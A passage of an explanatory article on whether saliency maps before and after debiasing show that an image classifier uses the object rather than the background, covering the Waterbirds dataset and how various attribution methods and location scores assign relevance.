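# Saliency maps as evidence that an image model uses the object and not the background

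## Background reliance and the before-and-after test

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "waterbird". It learns from labelled examples, but the labels do not specify which part of the picture they refer to. Classifiers therefore often learn to rely on the background as well as the object, or instead of it, and then fail when the object appears in an unusual setting. Researchers have devised many corrections for this. To check whether a correction worked, they often compare heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to the answer before and after it, looking for a shift from the background to the object. Researchers disagree about how much such a shift proves.

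### How a classifier comes to use the background

A classifier is trained to label birds "waterbird" or "landbird", and nearly all the waterbirds in its training pictures are on lakes or at sea. For each picture, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the higher logit. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps so that the logit of the correct class rises. A flat bill, ripples and a watery horizon all help to raise the waterbird logit because they all occur with that label, and nothing in the data marks the bill as the intended clue. When the trained network receives a picture of a mallard in a forest, the bird raises the waterbird logit, but the trees can raise the landbird logit more, so that the network labels the mallard a landbird.

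In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call decision rules "shortcuts" if they do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. The word also refers to the feature the rule relies on, here the background, which predicts the label in the training data but not in images where that link breaks. In one of their examples, a network recognises a cow on grass but misses it on a beach.

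They also built a toy example that shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. A small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answer on new pictures made in the same way, so accuracy on those pictures can't reveal which rule the network learned. When the shapes could also appear in the other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

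Machine learning researchers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set. Mallards in forests are then as rare in the test set as in the training set, so a classifier that fails on them loses almost no test accuracy.

How much a network relies on the background depends on how easy the background is to pick up, as well as on how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports experiments with bird pictures in which the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. The experimenters made the background harder or easier to pick up by removing patches, changing its colours, blurring it or adding noise. These changes affected the networks, including those already trained on a large general image collection.

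### The Waterbirds dataset

Most of the experiments on this question use one artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it from existing bird photographs that came with object masks, which mark the pixels belonging to the bird. They used the masks to cut out the birds, then pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or natural lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds.

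Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background, land and water, give four groups. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) added a harder version in which every bird in the training set appears on its matching background. The two versions are called Waterbirds-95% and Waterbirds-100%.

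| Group | Training images, 95% version | Training images, 100% version | Test images, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

The mallard in the forest belongs to the group of 56 images. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, but would misclassify every image in the two mismatched groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest, usually waterbirds on land.

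With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training data, to imitate a test set drawn from the same source. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so getting four in ten of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because the network classified every training image correctly, presumably by memorising the rare ones. When the experimenters stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and the average was still 93.8%.

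These baselines vary between laboratories. Petryk and colleagues, also with a ResNet-50, got a worst-group accuracy of 73.07% on the 95% version and 34.31% on the 100% version, so a gain over one paper's baseline can be smaller than the gap between two papers' baselines. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three landbird species are also mislabelled as waterbirds. Some apparent failures on waterbirds over land may therefore be correct classifications of mislabelled landbirds.

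### Two early cases

Someone has to think of the groups before accuracy can be measured for each one. Heatmaps became popular because they seemed able to expose a shortcut that nobody had listed. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, gives each pixel or region of an image a relevance score, which is meant to express how much it contributed to one output of the model. For the mallard, a map of the "landbird" logit might show high relevance on the tree trunks and little on the bird. The methods for computing relevance differ considerably, and their results do not always agree.

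"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. The paper describes a classifier trained on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, were shown to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

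This is good evidence that a map can help people notice a blatant shortcut, but weaker evidence about maps in general, because the developers had planted the fault and knew what the right explanation looked like. The students also saw the same ten pictures twice, and the second look may have helped some of them.

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two models scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. In the saliency maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's lay mostly in the bottom left corner, on a photographer's copyright tag. About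 a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, which nobody had planted and which had gone unnoticed when the benchmark was set up.

The case became famous through a later paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which tested the models on edited pictures. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse when the tag was removed, and it predicted "horse" when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The neural network's prediction for the horse picture stayed the same with or without the tag. The Fisher vector model also recognised boats by the water under them, and it predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck lying on land.

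In retrospect, much of the evidence comes from the editing. The map showed the researchers where to look, and removing the tag established that the model depended on it. This difference matters more now that Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) have found, in *Feature salience*, that maps highlight watermarks whether or not the model has learned to use them.

### The test, step by step

The before-and-after test uses saliency maps to check whether debiasing worked, rather than to find a shortcut as in both earlier cases. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the trained model that aims to reduce reliance on a shortcut.

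1. Train a baseline model in the ordinary way on data that contain the shortcut.
2. Debias it, or train a second copy with the debiasing method.
3. Give both models the same test images and compute an attribution map for each, with the same method and for the same class.
4. Score every map against the object mask, for instance by the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside it (the object share). Everything outside the mask counts as background.
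5. Compare the scores of the two models.

The phrase "for the same class" in step 3 is easy to overlook. If the baseline classifies the mallard as a landbird and the debiased model classifies it as a waterbird, then maps of each model's own answer explain different outputs, and the maps may differ partly for that reason.

Published versions of the before-and-after test range from looking at a few pictures to making a statistical comparison. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) is one of the informal ones. It examines a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, that tends to respond to surgeons' ink marks on the skin. In the baseline model's maps, fewer of the highlighted pixels lay on the lesion when ink was present. After debiasing, the most relevant pixels appeared to be back in the region of the lesion.

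Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, made this comparison quantitatively. Their classifier judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling, and they selected the training pictures so that neckties were correlated with the answer. They trained a baseline, applied several debiasing methods to it using a separate set of pictures with the same correlation, and then computed saliency maps on a test set without it. The marked region was the necktie, which should become less relevant after debiasing, so a lower score was better, whereas for birds the marked region is the object and a higher score is better.

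### Three claims

If the test succeeds on the mallard, most of the relevance lies on the trees before debiasing and on the bird afterwards. People draw conclusions of very different strength from this result.

The weakest claim is that relevance has moved, meaning that one method gave the same pixels different scores when applied to two models. The test measures this directly, so the main ways the claim could be wrong are errors in the masks or an unrepresentative choice of images.

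Saying that reliance has changed is a stronger claim. Reliance is how much a model's output changes when one changes a feature and holds the rest fixed. To measure the mallard classifier's reliance on the background, one would replace the forest with a lake, leave the bird as it is, and record how much the logits change. The before-and-after test does not make this kind of replacement, so it supports a claim about reliance only if the attribution method tracks reliance equally well for both models, which needs separate evidence.

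The strongest conclusion is that the model now classifies the mallard as a waterbird because of the features that make it one. This could be false even if the background no longer had any effect. The model might rely on a plumage colour that happens to be common among the waterbirds in this collection. All the relevance would then fall inside the mask, but the model would still be using a shortcut.

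Authors easily move from claims about saliency maps to claims about what the model relies on. Sztukiewicz and colleagues define a score as the average drop in relevance within the marked region, and take a positive value to suggest "a successful reduction in the model's reliance on these features". Elsewhere they describe shifts in the maps as shifts in the model's reasoning. They also measured behaviour, and most of their debiasing methods made error rates more equal between people with and without neckties, but that evidence is separate from the maps. Petryk and colleagues checked whether the most relevant point of each map fell on the bird, and presented this as a test of whether the model was right for the right reasons.

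### "Object only" is a choice of standard

Step 4 treats relevance on the object as good and relevance elsewhere as bad, a judgement that is often too strict. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses the two kinds of bird as its running example, points out that landbirds do live mostly on land. A birdwatcher who sees a blurred shape far out at sea is right to take the sea into account. In the 2016 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues found relevance on rail tracks for the class "train" and on tableware for "dining table", and thought this made perfect sense. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though missing context harms people's judgements much less than a network's. They add that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

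Ignoring context can also reduce accuracy. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on everyday photographs to keep their relevance on the objects, and found that, overall, better focus lowered classification performance somewhat. They attribute this to the test pictures containing the same context, which was still useful. A strict object-only standard suits Waterbirds because its makers balanced the test set so that the background gives no information about the bird.

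Even there, the standard depends on the question. In the 100% version, "waterbird" and "water" label exactly the same training pictures, so the set can equally well teach a classifier to recognise backgrounds. Petryk and colleagues used it this way, changing only the validation and test labels, and Rao and colleagues followed them. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the baseline got 43.4% of the waterbirds on land right when the correct answer was the bird, and 56.6% when it was the background. The two figures add up to 100 because any answer to such a picture is right under one labelling and wrong under the other.

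## How attribution methods assign relevance to pixels

The result of the before-and-after test depends on the attribution method as well as the model. For the same model and picture, one method can assign most of the relevance to the bird and another to the trees.

A model small enough to work through by hand makes this easy to see. It has one number for the object and one for the background, and its logit is

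$$z = 2 \times \text{object} + 1 \times \text{background}$$

In this image, object = 1 and background = 3, so the logit is 5. Debiasing lowers the background's weight from 1 to 0.2, which reduces the logit to 2.6. Setting the background to 0 would lower the logit by 3 before debiasing but only by 0.6 afterwards, so the model's reliance on the background has fallen by four-fifths. A useful saliency map should reflect that change.

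### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when one nudges a pixel. For an image $x$ and a class $c$ with logit $S_c$, it is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used to adjust the weights in training, gives a number for every pixel. In the small model, the gradient is just the two weights, 2 for the object and 1 for the background, so the object gets 67% of the relevance. The background's value of 3 doesn't affect this split, because the gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in each region, not how much each region added to it.

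The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of the input. In the same way, if the forest behind the mallard has already raised the landbird logit to a plateau, small changes to the trees don't affect the logit, so the trees get no relevance.

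Gradient maps of real networks also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about between images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

SmoothGrad worked well with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little difference. It changes nothing in the small model because the gradient is the same for every input.

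Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps for comparison, so they judged their own maps by eye. One criterion was visual coherence, for instance that the highlights lie only on the object and not on the background. By that standard, a map that correctly showed that the model relied on the background would have counted as poor.

### Input times gradient

Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. For a linear model, these products add up exactly to the logit. If the object has gradient 2 and value 1, and the background has gradient 1 and value 3, they contribute 2 and 3 to a logit of 5. The object's share is then 40%, compared with 67% using the plain gradient on the same model.

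Most image networks are piecewise linear, so they behave like a linear model in a small neighbourhood of any image. Rao and colleagues point out that multiplying a pixel's value by its gradient then gives that pixel's linear contribution. However, the neighbourhood may be tiny, and replacing a forest background with a lake moves the image far outside it.

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value makes the map depend on how colours are coded. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background never shows up in the map, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. For the same reason, the multiplication would shift relevance from a dark cormorant to the bright sea around it. It also copies edges from the photograph into the map, even where the gradients have none, so the map can look more like an outline of the object than the gradients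 warrant.

### Integrated Gradients and its reference image

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with plateaus. The user picks a reference image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any features, often a black one. (Most papers call it the "baseline", which has nothing to do with the baseline model.) The method then blends the reference into the real image in small steps, computes the gradient at every step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

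$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the function that flattens at 1, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the difference in input, 2, gives a relevance of 1, which matches the change in the function's output. The scores always add up to the logit of the image minus the logit of the reference image, a property called completeness.

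Completeness makes the scores look like a full account of the output, but they only account for the difference from the chosen reference. In the small model, three references give three different answers:

| Method | Relevance of object and background | Object's part | Object's part after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Input times gradient | 2 and 3 | 40% | 77% |
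| Integrated Gradients, reference object 0, background 0 | 2 and 3 | 40% | 77% |
| Integrated Gradients, reference object 0, background 3 | 2 and 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients, reference object 1, background 0 | 0 and 3 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are all correct. A reference with background = 3 is the same picture with the object removed, so the object is the only difference for the method to explain. The method therefore assigns the background no relevance, however the model uses it, and the map stays the same even when the model's reliance on the background falls by four-fifths.

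*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that pixels in a photograph get no relevance if they have the same colour as the reference image, even when they belong to the object. In its example, the black parts of a killer whale stay dark in the map when the reference is black. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the reference avoids this, but it gives more relevance to pixels that differ from their neighbours, so a smooth lake would tend to get less than a finely feathered bird. Another option is to average over many references drawn from the training images, but according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), that often overstates the importance of irrelevant background.

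*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reference on the model's decision boundary, where the model has no preference between the classes, and tests it on synthetic data. Such a reference would complicate a comparison of maps from before and after debiasing, because debiasing moves the boundary, and an image that is neutral for the original model may not be neutral for the debiased one. The path from the reference to the image also affects the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight blend with a path that reveals the least important features first, and its map of a flower pot has less noise outside the pot.

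### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag on the horse pictures with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts from the logit and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, unit $i$ gets a part of the relevance $R_j$ of each unit $j$ that it feeds into, in proportion to what it contributed:

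$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. In the small model, this again gives 2 and 3. For deep networks, people often prefer variants that pass relevance only through positive contributions, which keeps large positive and negative amounts from cancelling.

With such a variant, networks that compute the same function can produce different maps. Suppose that the small model first computes 2 × object + 3 × background = 11 in one unit and 2 × background = 6 in another, and then subtracts the second from the first. The output is still 5, and it is unchanged for every other input too. But only the first unit contributes positively, so it receives all the relevance and passes 2/11 of it to the object and 9/11 to the background. The object's share drops from 40% to 18%.

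Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same maps, a property they call implementation invariance. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients have this property, as do SmoothGrad and SHAP according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). LRP lacks it, so retraining could in principle move LRP's relevance from the trees to the bird by changing the network's internals without changing how it classifies.

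### Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE

Occlusion produces a saliency map without using gradients. The experimenter hides one patch of the picture at a time, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. The map shows the drop for each patch.

LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's coefficient is its relevance score. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the regions one by one, measures how much the output changes when each region is added, and averages that region's changes over all possible orders. If each pixel is a region, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, so in practice people sample a few orders and use larger regions.

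If hiding an input means setting it to 0, occlusion, LIME and SHAP all give 2 and 3 in the small model. They can disagree with gradient methods when the output depends on two inputs in combination. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3. Suppose the first input is the object and the second is the background. Integrated Gradients, with a reference of zero, assigns all the relevance to the object because only the smaller input limits the output. The Shapley value assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", but only the Integrated Gradients result would fully pass a test that requires all relevance to fall on the object.

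RISE uses random masks $M_i$ that leave some parts of the picture visible and hide others. Each mask is weighted by the probability $f_c$ that the model gives to the class when it sees only the visible parts. The relevance of a pixel $p$ is the average of the weighted masks at that pixel:

$$\text{RISE}(p) = \frac{M_1(p)\, f_c(M_1 \odot x) + \dots + M_N(p)\, f_c(M_N \odot x)}{N}$$

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used 4,000 masks per picture on an 8-by-8 grid. A region's score is based on the average output when it is visible rather than on the change it makes, which raises the scores of regions that don't affect the output. If the small model's logit is used instead of the probability and each region is visible half the time, the object gets 47% of the relevance before debiasing and 59% afterwards. Even a background with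 a weight of zero would keep a third of the relevance. Rescaling the map so that its lowest score is 0 removes this minimum share and changes the percentages again.

All these methods need something to put in place of the hidden pixels, which raises a version of the reference image problem. A grey patch cut along a bird's outline still shows the bird's shape. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may also drop merely because the training data contained no such pictures. Jia and colleagues compared filling with zeros and filling with a blurred copy, and found that the choice changed which model's maps best predicted its behaviour. Their explanation is that blurring can leave enough of the original evidence for the classifier to still recognise it.

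### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is among the most popular attribution methods for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where its pattern occurs. Later layers build on earlier ones, so their filters respond to larger and more meaningful patterns. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.

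1. Compute the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to every position in every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over all $Z$ positions of a map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Add up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and set negative totals to zero (an operation called ReLU).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

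The averaging in the second step can misplace relevance. Suppose the small model's two inputs are two positions in a single feature map, with activations of 1 for the object and 3 for the background. The gradients are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, so the relevance is 1.5 for the object and 4.5 for the background, and the object's share is 25%. After debiasing, the average gradient is 1.1 and the relevance is 1.1 and 3.3, so the object's share is still 25%. The share stays the same because a single weight applies to the whole map, even though one of the positions now has little effect on later layers. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, so their Grad-CAM maps do change when the relative weights of those feature maps change, but the problem remains within each feature map.

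In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG16, a standard convolutional network, by permanently setting to zero all connections from the lower part of the last feature maps, so that the bottom quarter of an image could not influence the output. After training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the modified network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the unmodified network.

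They then gave the model 200 pictures that each contained two animals of the same kind, one of them in the dead zone. Grad-CAM highlighted the dead zone too. They divided the magnitude of the map inside the zone (the square root of the sum of squares) by that of the whole map, and got about 22% on average. Six related methods scored between 18% and 56%. Only HiResCAM scored zero, because it multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position instead of by an average. In the small model it would give 40% before debiasing and 77% after.

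The fault does not affect Grad-CAM when it is applied to the last feature maps of a ResNet. The network averages each of these maps over all positions before a final linear layer computes the logits, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map and averaging it discards nothing. Most experiments on Waterbirds use a ResNet-50, so the fault does not affect them if they apply Grad-CAM to these maps.

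### Deep layers and the pixels beneath them

Grad-CAM's last step, which enlarges the grid and lays it over the photograph, has a weakness that does affect ResNets. An activation in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the picture, because each layer combines neighbouring positions from the layer before. The overlay wrongly suggests that each cell describes only the pixels beneath it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment incidentally measures the mismatch between rows of a feature map and the pixels at the same position. They cut off 9 of the 14 rows (64%) in the last feature maps, but the network lost only the bottom 24% of the picture, because the five remaining rows had already taken in information from further down. HiResCAM's enlarged maps were zero over 61% of the picture, including a large band of pixels that could still affect the output.

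A deep activation over the mallard may therefore carry information about the trees around it. Debiasing could increase the weight of that activation and shift the heatmap onto the bird, even while the forest still influences the answer through the same activation.

The choice of layer also sets the map's resolution. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the deepest feature maps usually measure 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 and shallow ones about 56 by 56, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026). Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small bird may occupy only two or three cells, and enlarging the grid to the size of the picture spreads relevance past the bird's edges. Shallow layers give finer maps, but these are noisier and distinguish less well between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a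 compromise between capturing what an object is and where it is. Since two papers can use different layers and both call the result Grad-CAM, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends always reporting which layer was used.

### Relevance maps for transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one extra token, which it uses at the end to compute the class. In every layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between tokens, and an attention matrix $A$ records how much each token receives from each of the others. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each have their own matrix.

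An early method, attention rollout, averages the attention matrices of the heads in each layer, adds a term for the part of each token that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The row for the extra token used for classification gives a map of how much of each patch has reached that token. The map is the same for every class, so it cannot separate evidence for "waterbird" from evidence for "landbird".

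The method that Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) use in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* adds the class by bringing in gradients. It multiplies every attention value by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, keeps the positive results and averages them over the heads. Starting from an identity matrix $R$, in which each token is relevant only to itself, it updates $R$ layer by layer:

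$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

The map is the extra token's row of $R$, arranged as a grid of patches. Chefer and colleagues show a map for an image of a bus in the snow that a transformer had labelled "snowplow", and they attribute the error to the snow.

This method partly solves the problem of deep positions because $R$ records which tokens have mixed. However, $R$ covers only how much one token attends to another, not what information passes between them or what the layers between the attention steps do with that information. A token over the bird may therefore get relevance for information that came from the background.

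### B-cos networks

The methods so far explain a model that someone has already trained. B-cos networks are built so that the explanation is part of the computation. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its inputs. A B-cos unit, whose weights have length 1, multiplies that sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; w^\top x, \qquad B > 1$$

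In a B-cos network, a unit's output is large only if its input resembles its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the pictures. For any given picture, the whole network is equivalent to a linear model with weights $W_k(x)$ for class $k$, and the products $W_k(x) \odot x$ give each pixel's contribution to the logit. Input times gradient assigns zero relevance to black pixels because their values are zero. B-cos networks avoid this by encoding each colour together with its opposite.

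Rao and colleagues describe these maps as faithful to the model, and arithmetically they are. But the weights $W_k(x)$ depend on the entire picture. Suppose a logit is the product of an object value and a background value, which are 3 and 1 in one picture. The logit can be written as a weight of 1 on the object value, which assigns all the relevance to the object, although the logit would be zero without the background. In the same way, the background can change a B-cos network's weights on a bird without receiving relevance for that effect. The maps also don't help with an existing ResNet, because a network must first be trained in this form or converted to it.

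### Which logit the map explains

Most maps explain a single logit, but a classifier chooses between classes by comparing them. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between the logits, as Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, stress:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{y_1}}{e^{y_1} + e^{y_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_1 - y_2)}}$$

Suppose a small model computes its "waterbird" logit as 2 × object + 1 × background and its "landbird" logit as 1 × background. The background raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the answer, which depends on their difference, 2 × object. If the background input is three times the object input, input times gradient gives the object 40% of the relevance for the waterbird logit but 100% for the difference. The opposite error is also possible. If a forest background raises only the landbird logit and causes the model to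 mistake a waterbird for a landbird, a map of the waterbird logit doesn't show the trees.

Piland and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the difference between the chosen logit and a summary of all the others. On unmanipulated ImageNet models, using the mean of the other logits gave the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary Grad-CAM on models with 1,000 classes, where the influences on the other 999 logits may largely average out. A two-class model has only one other logit, so this averaging can't happen, and explaining the difference seems safer.

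### Whether negative relevance counts

A forest background can also directly lower the "waterbird" logit. Suppose the logit is 2 × object − 1 × background. With the same inputs, it is −1, and input times gradient assigns +2 to the object and −3 to the background. Keeping only positive relevance gives the object a 100% share, even though the background outweighs it. Changing the background's weight from −1 to −0.2 leaves that share at 100%. With absolute values, the same change raises the object's share from 40% to 77%.

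Grad-CAM uses a ReLU to set negative totals to zero before anyone scores the map. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by saying that negative pixels probably belong to other categories in the picture, and that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class. This is sensible for finding a dog next to a cat, but it also removes the negative relevance of a misleading background, which the test is meant to detect. The loss matters most for groups such as waterbirds on land, where the background contradicts the label.

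Taking absolute values also has a drawback, because the map no longer distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. A gradient's sign often reflects only brightness. For example, it is negative for a dark ball on a light background and positive for a light ball on a dark one.

### Maps that depend on the architecture

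Even with all these choices fixed, the same method can behave differently on different networks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from networks trained to predict how authentic people judge an image to be. On average, maps from different architectures agreed only to a low or moderate degree, much less than maps from the same architecture. Explanations differed even between two versions of VGG. A before-and-after test should therefore use the same architecture throughout.

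Jia and colleagues found a more serious failure after training four networks to recognise nine patterns of defects on semiconductor wafers from 64-by-64-pixel images. On a ResNet18 with added attention modules, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. On DenseNet121, another convolutional network, the highlighted patch was usually in a lower corner. Both networks had a balanced accuracy (the average over the nine classes) of about 90%, so they were clearly using the defects. Yet the rank correlation between the heatmaps and the positions of the defects was 0.04 for the ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121.

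The overlays had partly concealed this, because the wafer showed through the blob and made the map look as if it varied with the defect. For one wafer with a defect in the centre, DenseNet121's Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower left, while an occlusion map of the same network highlighted the centre. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients were not zero and that the map explained the logit of the predicted class, and concluded that the gradient signal at those layers was at fault. Low resolution may have contributed, because both networks in their standard forms shrink an image by a factor of 32, which would leave a final grid of 2 by 2 cells, each covering a quarter of the wafer.

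The failure may not carry over to larger photographs. Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on 256-pixel pictures of industrial products, using networks already trained on ImageNet. In both convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did better than RISE at finding pixels whose removal lowered the model's confidence. But the wafer maps show why it helps to look at the raw heatmaps of many different pictures before scoring any of them. If the heatmaps had a fixed blob in the middle, where photographers tend to put the bird, most of the relevance would fall on the object both before and after debiasing, whatever the model was using.

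## Measuring how much relevance falls on the object

Most location scores were developed to rank attribution methods. Researchers kept the classifier fixed, ran several methods on it, and preferred the one whose maps best matched the labelled object. The before-and-after test instead keeps the method fixed and changes the classifier, so a difference that comes from how the score is computed can look like an effect of debiasing.

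Many methods give each pixel three relevance values, one per colour channel, which the evaluator has to combine into one before scoring. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried ten ways to combine them and reported the best one for each method and score. A test that compares models before and after a change needs to use the same rule for both, chosen in advance.

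### The pointing game

The simplest score looks only at the most relevant pixel. In the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, a map scores a hit if that pixel lies on the object and a miss otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

They also counted near misses of up to 15 pixels as hits, because some of their maps were only 7 cells across.

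Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which makes the pointing game easy. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, slightly better than LRP on one of the networks (68.1%). On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the same strategy scored only 27.7%.

The score also depends only on the pixel with the highest relevance. If that pixel is on a tree trunk and has only slightly more relevance than one on the mallard's head, a tiny change in the model can turn a miss into a hit. But debiasing could remove most of the relevance from the forest without changing the score, if a pixel on a trunk still has the highest relevance.

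### Object share and its chance level

The object share uses the whole map. With $R_i^+$ for the positive relevance of pixel $i$, it is

$$\text{object share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} R_i^+}{\sum_{i} R_i^+}$$

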